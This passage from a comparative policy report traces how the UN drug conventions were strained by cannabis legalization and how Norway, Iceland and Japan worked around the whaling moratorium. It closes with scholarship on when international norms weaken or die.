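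The United States had been the treaty's chief architect and its most active enforcer. Under American law the president reviews each year how well other countries cooperate against drugs, and successive administrations used that process to press for cannabis prohibition abroad. After Colorado and Washington voted to legalize cannabis in 2012, other governments could answer American demands for strict compliance by pointing to those states, but the demands continued. Two months after the votes, Bolivia rejoined the convention over American objections. In 2015, when Jamaica was discussing a legal cannabis market, the United States strongly opposed the idea on the grounds that Jamaica was a transit country for drugs. Jelsma and colleagues quote a prediction from 2014 that the flexibility the United States wanted for itself "may not extend to others at all".

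Still, the loss of American standing does not explain every legalization. Mujica announced his proposal five months before Colorado voted, so that vote cannot have prompted it. Canada is a more plausible case, because its government acted after several neighbouring states had opened legal markets and the US government had publicly argued for flexibility. But Canadian opinion already favoured legalization, and domestic politics might have produced the same law anyway.

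A later administration tried to reverse the accommodation when Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the Cole memo in January 2018. Within days, Vermont became the first state to legalize recreational cannabis through its legislature instead of a ballot initiative. At that point, nine states and the District of Columbia had legalized it. The count is now 24 states and the District, according to Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026).

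### Rescheduling and repeal in 2026

Federal law has also begun to change, in a limited way. The Controlled Substances Act has five schedules, separate from the treaty's, and had long kept cannabis in Schedule I, the strictest. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed moving all cannabis to Schedule III. The Trump administration took a narrower step first. On 28 April 2026, an order by Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche moved cannabis in FDA-approved medicines and cannabis covered by a state medical licence to Schedule III, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026).

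Blanche used the Single Convention as his legal basis. American law lets the attorney general place a drug in whichever schedule he considers most appropriate for meeting the country's obligations under the treaty. Mondaq's *Relief, Finally?* (2026) explains that he can do this without the scientific findings and public consultation the law otherwise requires. The convention also seems to have limited how far Blanche went. CRB Monitor's *CSA Schedule III Marijuana Summary* attributes the exclusion of recreational cannabis to the treaty's restriction of drug use to medical and scientific purposes. Blanche had more freedom with medical cannabis. According to Harris Sliwoski's *U.S. joins much of the world in acknowledging medical marijuana*, he wrote that several scheduling options would have satisfied the convention.

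Recreational cannabis therefore remains in Schedule I. A Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) hearing on moving all cannabis to Schedule III ended on 15 July (Caceres and Steel, 2026, *Loper Bright Unlikely To Upend DEA Rescheduling Challenges*). By 6 November, both sides had filed their final briefs, but the judge had not yet issued a recommendation (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). A decision could come by the end of the year. Even if all cannabis moved to Schedule III, recreational shops would still violate federal law, because Schedule III drugs require a prescription.

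Opponents have also asked a federal appeals court to reverse the medical order (Reisman, *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*, 2026). The DEA, meanwhile, has tried to separate the medical trade from the rest. In October it told medical businesses with pending applications to stop dealing with companies that had neither registered with the agency nor applied on time. The same court temporarily suspended that restriction on 25 November without ruling on its merits (National Law Review, *Where You Stand Depends on Where You Sit*, 2026). The federal government is thus rebuilding its policy around Article 4(c)'s distinction between medical and other use, which 24 states ignore.

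On 3 November 2026 Massachusetts became the first state to vote on repealing a law that permits recreational cannabis sales. Voters there had approved legalization in 2016 by 54% to 46%. Question 8 would have ended licensed recreational sales from January 2028 and banned home growing, but kept medical cannabis and possession of up to an ounce legal, according to High Times' *Massachusetts Marijuana Repeal*. About 75.6% of voters rejected it, with an estimated 91% of the votes counted, according to Associated Press figures reported in High Times' *How to Lose 3 to 1 and Call It a Win*. High Times favours legal cannabis, but *2026 midterms* (2026), from the public radio station WAMC, confirms the outcome.

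The repeal campaign was well funded, so a lack of money does not explain the size of its defeat. Smart Approaches to Marijuana, the main national group opposed to legalization, put more than $3.7 million into a contest where total spending approached $6.5 million. The group now hopes for a vote in Maine in 2027. On the day of the repeal vote, about two-thirds of Idaho voters rejected an amendment that would have let only the legislature legalize cannabis (High Times, *The Midterms Were Very Good for Legal Weed. Here’s Everything That Changed*). Cannabis remains illegal in Idaho, even for patients.

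Massachusetts is one fairly liberal state, so its vote is weak evidence of how repeal would do in Ohio or Montana. But it does suggest that a legal market is hard to close by referendum once it has operated for years. Alaskans did vote in 1990 to make cannabis possession a crime again, but Alaska then had no licensed shops, no cannabis taxes and no industry to defend them.

### How legalization spread and where it narrowed

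In December 2020, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted by a narrow majority to remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the Single Convention, a list of especially dangerous drugs with little medical value, for which the treaty recommends extra restrictions. The evidence for listing cannabis there was poor, since international experts had last reviewed the drug in 1935. WHO began a new review in 2018 and recommended the removal. The vote made medical use more respectable, but cannabis stayed in Schedule I and recreational sales remained unlawful under the treaty.

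Germany legalized possession and home growing in April 2024 and allowed non-profit growing clubs later that year. The government had planned licensed shops but dropped them after talks with the European Commission about EU rules. The international law that effectively restrained Germany came from the European Union, which has courts and can impose fines, while Canada had faced only the INCB.

Thailand took cannabis off its list of narcotics in 2022, and thousands of shops opened before the country had a proper law to regulate them. In June 2025 the health ministry began requiring a prescription for cannabis flower. The change brought Thailand closer to complying with Article 4(c), but there is little reason to think the treaty caused it. The timing suggests that domestic politics did, because the party that had championed legal cannabis had left the governing coalition only days before. The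 case shows that legalization can be partly reversed, particularly when a government opened the market by administrative order and voters never approved it.

### A proposal to change the treaty among some of its parties

Jelsma and colleagues proposed an alternative to open breach for legalizing states. It relies on Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, which lets two or more parties modify a treaty "between themselves alone", a process called *inter se* modification. Canada and Uruguay, for example, could sign an agreement permitting each other to produce, trade and use cannabis for non-medical purposes. The Single Convention would stay the same for all other parties, and the two countries would still owe them their existing duties.

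If the original treaty does not itself provide for such agreements, Article 41 sets conditions:

- the treaty must not prohibit the modification;
- the modification must not affect the other parties' rights or their ability to carry out their own obligations;
- it must not depart from a provision that is essential to the object and purpose of the treaty as a whole.

Most agreements of this kind add stricter rules. Groups of countries have created nuclear-free zones, for instance, which go further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A cannabis agreement would relax a rule. Jelsma and colleagues argue that the drafting history of Article 41 allows this too, since the article's conditions would have little purpose if states could only use it to tighten a treaty. They describe the result as something like a collective reservation. It would need no consensus and no withdrawal, and it could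 let small farmers in traditional cannabis-growing countries sell to the new legal markets.

The INCB argued in its brief to the Canadian Senate that no state could depart from the cannabis provisions in this way. Whether that is right depends largely on the purpose of the Single Convention. A well-regulated cannabis market might be compatible with the convention if its purpose is to protect health and welfare, as the preamble suggests. But an agreement to sell cannabis for pleasure would directly contradict the convention if its purpose is to confine drugs to medicine and science, which the board calls the heart of the whole framework. The text partly supports both readings, and no court has decided between them.

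A related difficulty is to whom Canada owes the duty. Trade duties often run between pairs of countries, so two governments can waive them without affecting a third. But Article 4(c) governs what happens inside each country, and Canada arguably owes compliance to all the parties at once. If so, Uruguay's consent could not release Canada from its duty to Russia. Jelsma and colleagues also acknowledge that cannabis might leak into neighbouring countries that still ban it, which would give them a case that the agreement affects their rights. They acknowledge too that it is unclear whether the INCB would agree to include recreational cannabis in its system of estimates and statistics.

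In its reply to the board, WOLA agreed that the treaties do not permit legal regulation of non-medical cannabis, but it defended modification because governments were going ahead with regulation anyway. It argued that a joint agreement would do less damage to international law than denying the breach, or than a growing number of separate reservations and doubtful reinterpretations. This is a reasonable argument for preferring a joint agreement, but it does not show that the agreement would meet the conditions of Article 41.

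No group of states has concluded such an agreement. The United States is unlikely to join one while federal law bans recreational cannabis, and EU law would complicate Germany's membership. The governments that have legalized also have little incentive to seek one. They would have to admit in writing that they are breaking the treaty, start a dispute with countries such as Russia, and perhaps lose the legal argument, all to solve a problem that does them very little harm.

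### Effects on the rest of the drug regime

The INCB warned that legal cannabis would weaken drug control as a whole. On paper this has not happened. The treaty's membership and central rule remain in place, and no party has opened a legal recreational market in heroin or cocaine. In a June 2018 statement on Canada's law, the UN drugs office reminded governments that they had unanimously reaffirmed the goals of the three drug conventions two years earlier (UNODC, 2018).

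Legalization shows signs of spreading to other drugs within the United States. Oregon and Colorado now license supervised sessions with psilocybin, the active drug in certain mushrooms. A separate UN convention of 1971 restricts the drug. As with cannabis, voters approved the change through ballot initiatives that conflict with federal law, and federal officials have largely tolerated it. This is a small effect after more than a decade, but it is the kind the board predicted.

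Any harm done by the breaches is hard to separate from a drift that was already under way. Since the late 1990s especially, a growing number of governments have stopped jailing people for possession or have set up medical cannabis schemes. Jelsma and colleagues call this "soft defection", in which a state stays formally within the treaty while moving away from its prohibitionist aims. They observe that the board has changed its own interpretation of several such policies over time. They also think soft defection helps to keep the old treaty in place, because a government that can already do most of what it wants has less reason to demand reform. Open breach may also help the treaty survive, because the countries where opposition to the ban is greatest no longer need to change the text.

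The damage is easier to see in what the INCB knows about the market. After Bolivia's reservation, the INCB invited the country to send separate estimates and statistics for legal coca. It has no equivalent arrangement for recreational cannabis, because it does not accept that this trade can be legal. The reservation brought a tolerated practice under international supervision, while the breaches created large commercial cannabis markets outside it.

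Jelsma and colleagues fear that other governments could use the American argument for flexibility to excuse breaches of quite different treaties. Russia's criticism of Canada shows that rivals will exploit a breach in debate, but Russia was demanding compliance, not claiming a similar freedom for itself. Nobody has yet produced a convincing example, such as a government citing cannabis to justify breaking an arms treaty.

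The breaches may have stayed contained because legal cannabis in Canada does little harm to a country that still bans it, apart from some smuggling, and because the same treaty gives every party a supply of medical opioids and help against traffickers. Governments therefore had good reasons to keep the rest of the system while ignoring one rule. They have also continued to enforce the system against less powerful dissenters. The United States, for example, spoke against Bolivia's attempt to have the coca leaf reclassified.

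## Case history: the whaling moratorium and Japan's exit

The drug treaty gave Canada and Uruguay no easy lawful way to sell cannabis, so they broke it. The whaling convention is more permissive, and the three countries that still allow commercial whaling have rarely needed to break it. Norway refused to accept the moratorium, and Iceland left the convention and came back with a reservation. Japan objected at first, then hunted under research permits, and left in 2019 after the Commission rejected a compromise Japan had proposed.

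### A ban without an end date

Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), and hunted some species close to extinction. Governments that wanted a ban still struggled to win the required three-quarters of the vote. In 1980, 14 governments supported a ban on hunting sperm whales, six opposed it and four abstained, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*. Abstentions do not count, so the proposal had 70% support and failed.

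The Commission had 24 members at that time, and more joined over the next two years. On 23 July 1982, 37 governments took part in a vote on ending all commercial whaling, which passed by 25 to 7 with five abstentions (Reuters, 1982). Support was 78% of the votes cast for or against, and the ban would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it. Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil voted against. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* lists those seven and Spain, which did not vote against the ban, as the countries that had whaling industries at the time. Since the sperm whale vote, opposition had grown by one country and support by eleven. The ban's supporters seem to have won mainly because the Commission grew, and they had persuaded almost none of the countries that would have to stop hunting.

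The new rule, paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season. The Commission promised to keep it "under review, based upon the best scientific advice", according to the text in the University of Oregon's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. By 1990 at the latest, the Commission would assess the effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits. But the rule had no expiry date, and changing it would take another three-quarters vote. Just over a quarter of the voting members could therefore keep the ban in place indefinitely, whatever the review found.

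The Commission did assess several stocks, and in 1994 it adopted the Revised Management Procedure, a cautious method for calculating safe catches, but it has never used the method to set a commercial limit. Herro reported in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* that in June 2006 supporters of whaling won a vote by 33 to 32 on a resolution that called the moratorium "no longer necessary". Lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

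Japan still treats the review as a broken promise. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) accused the Commission of never properly considering a change to the moratorium, despite a legal obligation to do so by 1990. The complaint is only partly fair, since the Commission was obliged to consider new limits but not to adopt them. But a government that had accepted the ban as temporary would have found no realistic way to end it.

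### Article V and Norway's objection

Article V of the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946) gives governments ninety days to object to a new rule in the Schedule. If one of them objects, the rest get at least another ninety days. A whaling country can therefore wait to see whether its competitors accept a limit before deciding whether to accept it.

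Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to paragraph 10(e) in time, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983. Norway and Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's membership, have never withdrawn theirs, so the moratorium does not bind them.

Norway's objection left it free to continue commercial whaling, but it stopped after 1987 and ran small research hunts for a few years. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, an American campaign group. The United States formally found that Norway was undermining the Commission, which allowed President Clinton to impose trade sanctions, but he declined.

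Norway's commercial catch rose from 157 minke whales in 1993 to a peak of 736 in 2014 and stood at 581 in 2022, for a total of 15,375 over the thirty years, according to International Whaling Commission records. For 2026 the government set a quota of 1,641, an increase of 235 (IceNews, *Norway faces concerns as whaling quota increases for 2026*, 2026). Officials described the increase as largely administrative because it carries over whales left uncaught in earlier seasons, so the quota is a poor guide to how much whaling takes place.

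Objecting has had little downside for Norway. It needed no vote or court ruling, its objection does not expire, and it remains a member of the Commission. Norway also holds a reservation to the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, a separate treaty that bans international trade in whale products. Japan and Iceland hold similar reservations, so all three can lawfully sell whale meat to one another.

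### Japan's objection and the American threat

Japan could have hunted on the same terms as Norway. Under its objection, it killed 5,519 minke, sperm and Bryde's whales over two Antarctic seasons and two years of coastal hunting, according to the Commission's records. Statista wrongly attributes that total to the 1985/86 season alone.

The United States then forced Japan to choose between whaling and fishing. A 1979 American law, the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, required the government to cut a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half if it found that the country was undermining the Commission. Japan's catch in those waters was worth far more than its whaling. In a 1984 agreement, Japan promised to drop its objection and the United States promised not to impose the penalty. Japan gave notice in 1986 that it was withdrawing the objection, and the withdrawal took effect in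 stages between May 1987 and April 1988.

The threat reduced whaling sharply but did not end it. In the 1986/87 Antarctic season, Japan's fleet killed 1,941 minke whales under its objection to the moratorium. The next season it killed 273 under a research permit, a fall of 86%.

American leverage was also short-lived. The United States was gradually reserving its fishing grounds for its own boats, and by 1988 Japan had lost its quota there anyway. By then Japan could not restore its objection, because the period for objecting had ended years before.

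### Research permits under Article VIII

A government that issues a research permit under Article VIII sets its own catch limit and conditions, and the rest of the convention does not apply to the hunt. The article also requires the permit holder to process the whales as far as practicable, so selling meat from research hunts is lawful.

Japan's first Antarctic programme, JARPA, began in 1987. The government had proposed to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year, but it dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke target to about 300, which it later raised to about 400. In 2005 it began a larger programme, JARPA II, with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. A separate programme in the North Pacific started in 1994.

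Between 1987 and 2019 Japan killed 17,637 whales under research permits, 12,064 in the Antarctic and 5,573 in the North Pacific, according to the Commission's records. Critics regarded the research as commercial whaling in disguise. The Commission could review and comment on each plan but could not refuse a permit.

### The judgment of 2014

Australia sued Japan over JARPA II at the International Court of Justice in May 2010, and New Zealand intervened. Japan argued that Article VIII covered the programme and that none of the Schedule's bans applied to it, according to the summary of the Court's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014). The Court gave its judgment on 31 March 2014.

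The Court did not ask whether whaling is right or whether the research was good science. It set a test in two parts:

- whether the programme involved scientific research;
- whether its design and implementation, in its use of lethal methods, were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

It also held that the answer could not depend only on what the government issuing the permit believed. Otherwise, Japan's permits would have been almost impossible to challenge, because Article VIII lets that government decide how many whales may be killed.

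JARPA II met the first part of the test, since the judges accepted that its activities could broadly count as research, but it failed the second. Japan had roughly doubled the minke target without a convincing scientific reason, and it could not show that it had studied whether non-lethal methods would work instead. The samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to answer the programme's questions. The fleet also fell far short of its plan, killing no humpbacks, 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and only 103 minke whales in 2012/13, yet Japan never revised its aims or targets. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, neither of which addressed its stated objectives.

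The Court found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had therefore violated the moratorium. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for JARPA II. It did not forbid research whaling in general, and it held that selling the meat did not by itself make a permit unlawful. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, noted that the ruling did not affect Japan's North Pacific hunt or the hunts of Norway and Iceland.

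Japan obeyed the order and killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. It then began a smaller programme there, NEWREP-A, which took between 333 and 335 minke whales in each of the next four seasons. This was well below the old target of 850, but about two-thirds more than the fleet's average catch in the four seasons before the judgment, when protest ships had often disrupted the hunt. In October 2015 Japan excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so Australia could not easily have brought a second case.

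The Court was much more powerful than the INCB, which could only criticize Canada. It stopped a programme run by a rich and determined government. But it could enforce only the convention, which still allowed research whaling.

### Iceland's exit and return

Iceland voted against the moratorium in 1982, but its parliament decided by a single vote in 1983 not to object to it, partly out of concern for Iceland's fish sales in the United States. The ban therefore bound Iceland, which hunted under research permits until 1989 and left the convention in 1992. The Commission's records show no Icelandic catch between 1990 and 2002.

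Iceland applied to return with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). The convention has no article on reservations like the one Bolivia used, so the members had to decide whether to accept Iceland's. They refused in 2001, but in October 2002 they voted 19 to 18 to admit Iceland with the reservation. To make the reservation more acceptable, Iceland had promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006. Several members have never recognised the reservation, and the Animal Welfare Institute (2018) still calls it disputed.

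Iceland left its convention and returned with an exception nine years before Bolivia withdrew from its own. Iceland was outside for ten years and Bolivia for thirteen months. Iceland could have obtained the same exception in 1983 by sending a letter of objection. Under the reservation, whalers killed 1,000 fin whales (including a few fin-blue hybrids) and 454 minke whales between 2006 and 2022.

The hunt has nevertheless been irregular. Iceland caught no fin whales in 2016, 2017, 2019, 2020 or 2021, and Hvalur, the only company that hunts them, stayed in port in 2024. An outgoing government issued new licences in December 2024 that run until 2029, but Hvalur stayed in port again in 2025, blaming poor market conditions in Japan. Iceland's whaling industry may therefore be at risk even though the country's legal position is secure.

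### Florianópolis and the withdrawal

Japan tried for decades to get the moratorium changed from within. One attempt came close in 2010, when the Commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a ten-year interim arrangement. Supporters expected it to substantially reduce the number of whales killed by limiting hunts that the Commission did not control. Australia and many campaign groups opposed it because they feared it would legitimise commercial whaling, and the talks failed. Like the states that blocked Bolivia's amendment, the opponents preferred a strict text that some countries were evading to a looser one that might have constrained those countries more.

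Japan made its last proposal at the Commission's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, in September 2018. The package would have created a committee on sustainable whaling and allowed catch limits for abundant stocks. Japan also sought to let a simple majority change the Schedule. Members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27. Several Pacific, Caribbean and African states voted with Japan, while South Korea and Russia abstained. Russia said it did not want to divide the Commission further.

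Japan's proposal won 40% of the votes, short of the 75% it needed and below the narrow majority of 2006. The same meeting adopted a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) called the proposal a substantial compromise and concluded from its defeat that countries with different views on whaling could not coexist in the Commission.

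Japan announced its withdrawal on 26 December 2018. Under Article XI, a country that gives notice by 1 January leaves on 30 June of the same year, so the announcement came less than a week before the deadline. Commercial whaling began on 1 July 2019 in Japan's territorial sea and its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left the convention. Law was probably one reason. Article VIII exempts only member governments, so after leaving, Japan would have had no exemption for hunting in the Antarctic sanctuary. The Australian Government's *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018) called the decision to leave extremely disappointing. Yet Australia had gone to court to stop the Antarctic hunt, and the withdrawal ended it after the judgment had failed to.

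### What Japan caught before and after

Japan's first commercial quota was 227 whales for the second half of 2019. The recorded catch was 256, because the fleet took 187 Bryde's whales, exceeding its initial limit of 150. The government probably raised that limit by drawing on a reserve, as its quota system permits.

The table compares Japan's last full year of research whaling with two years of commercial whaling and with the catch limits for 2025. The catch figures come from the International Whaling Commission's records and the limits from the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2025*.

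| Species and area | 2018 catch (research) | 2020 catch (commercial) | 2022 catch (commercial) | 2025 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minke, Antarctic | 334 | 0 | 0 | no hunt |
| Minke, North Pacific | 171 | 95 | 58 | 144 |
| Bryde's, North Pacific | 0 | 187 | 187 | 153 |
| Sei, North Pacific | 135 | 25 | 25 | 56 |
| Fin, North Pacific | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 640 | 307 | 270 | 413 |

The Antarctic figure for 2018 covers the season that ended in early 2019. Japan's total catch fell by 52% between 2018 and 2020, almost entirely because Antarctic hunting ended. The North Pacific catch was nearly the same in both years (306 whales in 2018 and 307 in 2020), although the fleet switched largely to Bryde's whales.

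Japan killed fewer whales after it left the conservation treaty, but that doesn't show that withdrawing was good for whales in the long run, because its catch limits have since grown. In 2019 Japan told the Commission's scientists that it would hunt only minke, Bryde's and sei whales, whose populations the scientists had assessed as abundant. In 2024 it added the fin whale, the second-largest animal on Earth, and caught 30, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan. It also caught 175 Bryde's whales and 25 sei whales in 2024.

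Japan defends the fin whale hunt by pointing to the size of the stock. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs estimates that 19,299 fin whales live in the north-western Pacific, so a limit of 60 is about 0.3% of them. For each of the four species, the annual limit is below 1% of the estimated stock. Japan says it calculates these limits with the Commission's method. But whales in Japanese waters may not mix freely with the wider population. Participants in a review published by the Fisheries Agency suggested that fin whale catches taken only in those waters would need to be 30% to 40% lower than if mixing were perfect. Since Japan left the Commission, it decides for itself how to respond to such advice.

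Catches remain below some of the limits. In 2025 whalers caught 88 of the 144 minke whales allowed, according to Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido*. The limit for 2026 is 145. Weak demand for whale meat may be holding catches down more than any rule.

### Whether other countries followed

Some conservationists feared in 2019 that South Korea, Russia or one of Japan's allies in the Commission would leave as well. Article XI of the convention makes it easy to follow another country out, since any member that receives a copy of a withdrawal notice has a month to give its own notice and can then leave on the same day as the first country. No other whaling country used this provision.

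The catch records show no commercial whaling by South Korea or Russia between 2019 and 2022. South Korea reported between 2 and 12 whales a year as illegal catches, and Russia's only catches were by indigenous communities. The evidence for later years is less direct, but the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group with good reason to name new offenders, still listed only Japan, Norway and Iceland as commercial whaling countries.

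Russia could lawfully resume commercial whaling without leaving the convention, because its objection still stands, but it has not done so. The Soviet Union killed 3,028 minke whales in each of its last two Antarctic seasons and then stopped. Canada left the convention in 1982 and has not resumed commercial whaling either, although its indigenous hunters take a few bowhead whales. A lawful way out of the ban apparently leads to commercial whaling only where a government still wants the industry.

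Japan's departure may even have made the moratorium harder to change. When the Commission met in Lima in September 2024, members voted 37 to 12 for a resolution backing the moratorium, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Norway voted against, Iceland abstained, and Japan no longer had a vote. Members also used the resolution to criticize Japan's recent expansion of commercial whaling, but it could not bind Japan, which had left the Commission.

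The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran Japan's research hunts, notes that Japan still attends the Commission as an observer and supplies ships and researchers for a joint survey of North Pacific whales. Other governments still get some of the information they received when Japan was a member. The INCB has less information about the recreational cannabis trade.

Measured by the number of whales killed, the ban has been a success. The Environmental Investigation Agency counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024, fewer than whalers killed in a single year in the 1960s. The moratorium is not the only cause of the decline, since depleted stocks had already made much of the industry unprofitable. But whaling through the loopholes never came close to the industry's earlier scale.

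### Why Japan persisted

Whaling has long been a tiny industry in Japan, so its economic value cannot easily explain thirty years of diplomatic trouble. Bureaucratic interest is a common explanation. The Institute of Cetacean Research, founded in 1987, held the research permits, and the Fisheries Agency oversaw the programme and its subsidies. The International Court of Justice found evidence that funding considerations, as well as science, had influenced the design of JARPA II. Public funding has continued since the exit, at about 5.07 billion yen a year, according to *捕鯨対策*, a whaling budget document from the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries.

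This better explains why research whaling continued than why Japan ended it. The officials and scientists who depended on the Antarctic programme had reasons to keep it going. The Iruka & Kujira (Dolphin & Whale) Action Network (2018), a Japanese campaign group, suggested that the government wanted a way out of the research programme, partly because it would have had to pay to refurbish deteriorating equipment. Electoral politics also favoured coastal whaling. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe represented Shimonoseki, the Antarctic fleet's home port, and Toshihiro Nikai, the ruling party's secretary-general, represented the old whaling town of Taiji. Commercial whaling near Japan let the government support whaling towns without paying for Antarctic voyages.

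National identity also has some force as an explanation. The foreign ministry's withdrawal statement appealed to the long history of whaling and to the communities that live by it. But that argument applies better to coastal whaling than to a factory ship processing Bryde's whales far offshore, and in 2022 coastal boats took 58 whales while the factory-ship fleet took 212.

When US pressure made Japan give up its objection, Japan turned to research permits. When the Court struck down one programme, Japan designed another, and it left after losing the vote in Florianópolis. Resentment of foreign pressure could explain this pattern, but a government acting mainly out of defiance would have tried to keep the Antarctic hunt, which had attracted the most foreign criticism, and Japan gave it up. The Fisheries Agency of Japan gives a more calculated reason in its policy overview, *捕鯨をめぐる情勢* (2025).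 It fears that the case for protecting whales could spread to other species that Japan fishes, such as tuna. Japan's tuna industry is worth much more than its whaling, so stubbornly defending whaling might have made sense as a way to discourage other bans.

Japan says it left because the moratorium had outlived its scientific purpose, and this is a serious argument. Article V requires rules in the Schedule to be based on scientific findings and to take account of the whaling industry, and the Commission has a method for calculating safe catches but declines to use it. If the ban existed only to let stocks recover, it would be hard to justify for a population of more than 20,000 minke whales from which Japan wants to take 167 a year.

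Many members, however, no longer see recovery as the ban's only purpose and oppose killing whales for profit even when the species is abundant. Judge Hisashi Owada, who dissented from the 2014 judgment, described a dispute over whether the convention should be read in light of how attitudes to whales have changed since 1946 or as the agreement to manage a resource that its drafters created. The majority declined to settle that dispute.

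The scientific argument explains why Japan considered the ban unfair, and it fits the present commercial hunt fairly well. It explains JARPA II much less well, because the Court found that programme's sample sizes unreasonable for its own scientific aims. Bureaucratic interest and fear of further bans seem to explain the research hunts better. By 2018 the vote in Florianópolis had shown that the moratorium would stay, and the cost of the Antarctic programme had made leaving more attractive. The available evidence does not show which mattered more to Abe's government.

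## Comparative studies of international norms that weakened

Coca, cannabis and whaling differ in too many ways for their histories alone to show which features make a ban likely to weaken. Political scientists have looked for a pattern by comparing other international norms (shared expectations about how states should behave). Their conclusions conflict, partly because they disagree about whether a norm can die at all.

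### When a challenged norm dies

In the 1990s most researchers studied how norms arise and spread, and they tended to treat an established norm as settled. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) attribute this to the fact that scholars who believed norms influence states were trying to convince colleagues who doubted that ideas had any independent effect, and a weakening norm seemed to support the doubters' case.

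Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, gave one of the few early accounts of how norms decline. They argue that a state openly disobeys a norm and goes unpunished, other states start to disobey it too, and eventually governments stop calling the practice a violation. Their cases include the norms against hiring mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann object that Panke and Petersohn never examine the last step in their case studies.

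A second article by Panke and Petersohn, *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), examines why successful challengers abolish some norms and only limit others, and illustrates its answer with six case studies from international security. Challengers often try to renegotiate a norm that belongs to an international organization or treaty regime, but stop complying with one that does not. Either way, their chances depend on their strength relative to the norm's defenders.

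When the challengers are stronger, the result depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its setting is. A vague norm in a stable setting survives with a narrower meaning, while a precise norm in a changing setting disappears because it cannot be reinterpreted.

### Why Percy and Sandholtz see change instead of death

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, re-examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying: the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states should formally declare war. They concluded that each had become obsolete, given way to another norm or changed in scope, but that none was disappearing.

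Percy and Sandholtz think earlier researchers made two mistakes. One was to study each norm in isolation, although norms belong to larger structures that help them recover. The other was to treat compliance as the main sign of strength, although compliance rises and falls over time. Percy and Sandholtz prefer to look at long periods, because a norm that seems to be declining may reappear later in a modified form.

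Whether the norm against mercenaries has weakened depends on how it is measured. Petersohn (2021), in *The anti-mercenary norm and the market for combat force*, observes that a market for combat services has grown since 2013 although nobody has revised the norm that bans them. He also finds that complying is still the best strategy for some actors, which suggests that the norm is not dead. But the return of combat contractors prompted no debate about the norm, and a violation that nobody condemns is stronger evidence that a norm has weakened than one that causes an outcry. *A Rational-constructivist Explanation for the Evolution and Decline of the Norm* argues instead that some leaders adopted a new norm at the end of the twentieth century that made mercenaries legitimate again.

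The ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter is better evidence that norms can be resilient. In 1970 the lawyer Thomas Franck asked who had killed it, and a year later Louis Henkin replied that the reports of its death were greatly exaggerated. *Norm Contestation in the Law Against War* (Lesch and Marxsen, 2023) shows that scholars have repeated Franck's diagnosis many times since, usually after a major violation. It also points out that violators usually invoke the law to excuse themselves, which in principle confirms the law, and that condemnation by other states can strengthen it.

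Much of the disagreement, however, is about definitions. Percy and Sandholtz define death as ceasing to exist in any form, and they think this happens only when the whole area of activity that a norm regulates vanishes. Hardly any norm could die by that definition. If a ban acquired so many exceptions that anyone could carry on the activity, Percy and Sandholtz could still call this modification. A government deciding whether to rely on a ban needs to know how much of the activity the modified rule would allow.

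### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann use the legal theorist Klaus Günther's distinction between two kinds of dispute over a norm. In a dispute over application, everyone accepts the norm but disagrees about whether it covers a particular situation and what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, the challengers deny that the norm should bind anyone.

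Disputes over how a norm applies are normal, because no drafter can foresee every case, and they often strengthen the norm by clarifying it. But disputes over whether the norm is valid at all tend to weaken it, particularly once they become constant. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as compliance is fairly high and the states it binds still call breaches of it violations.

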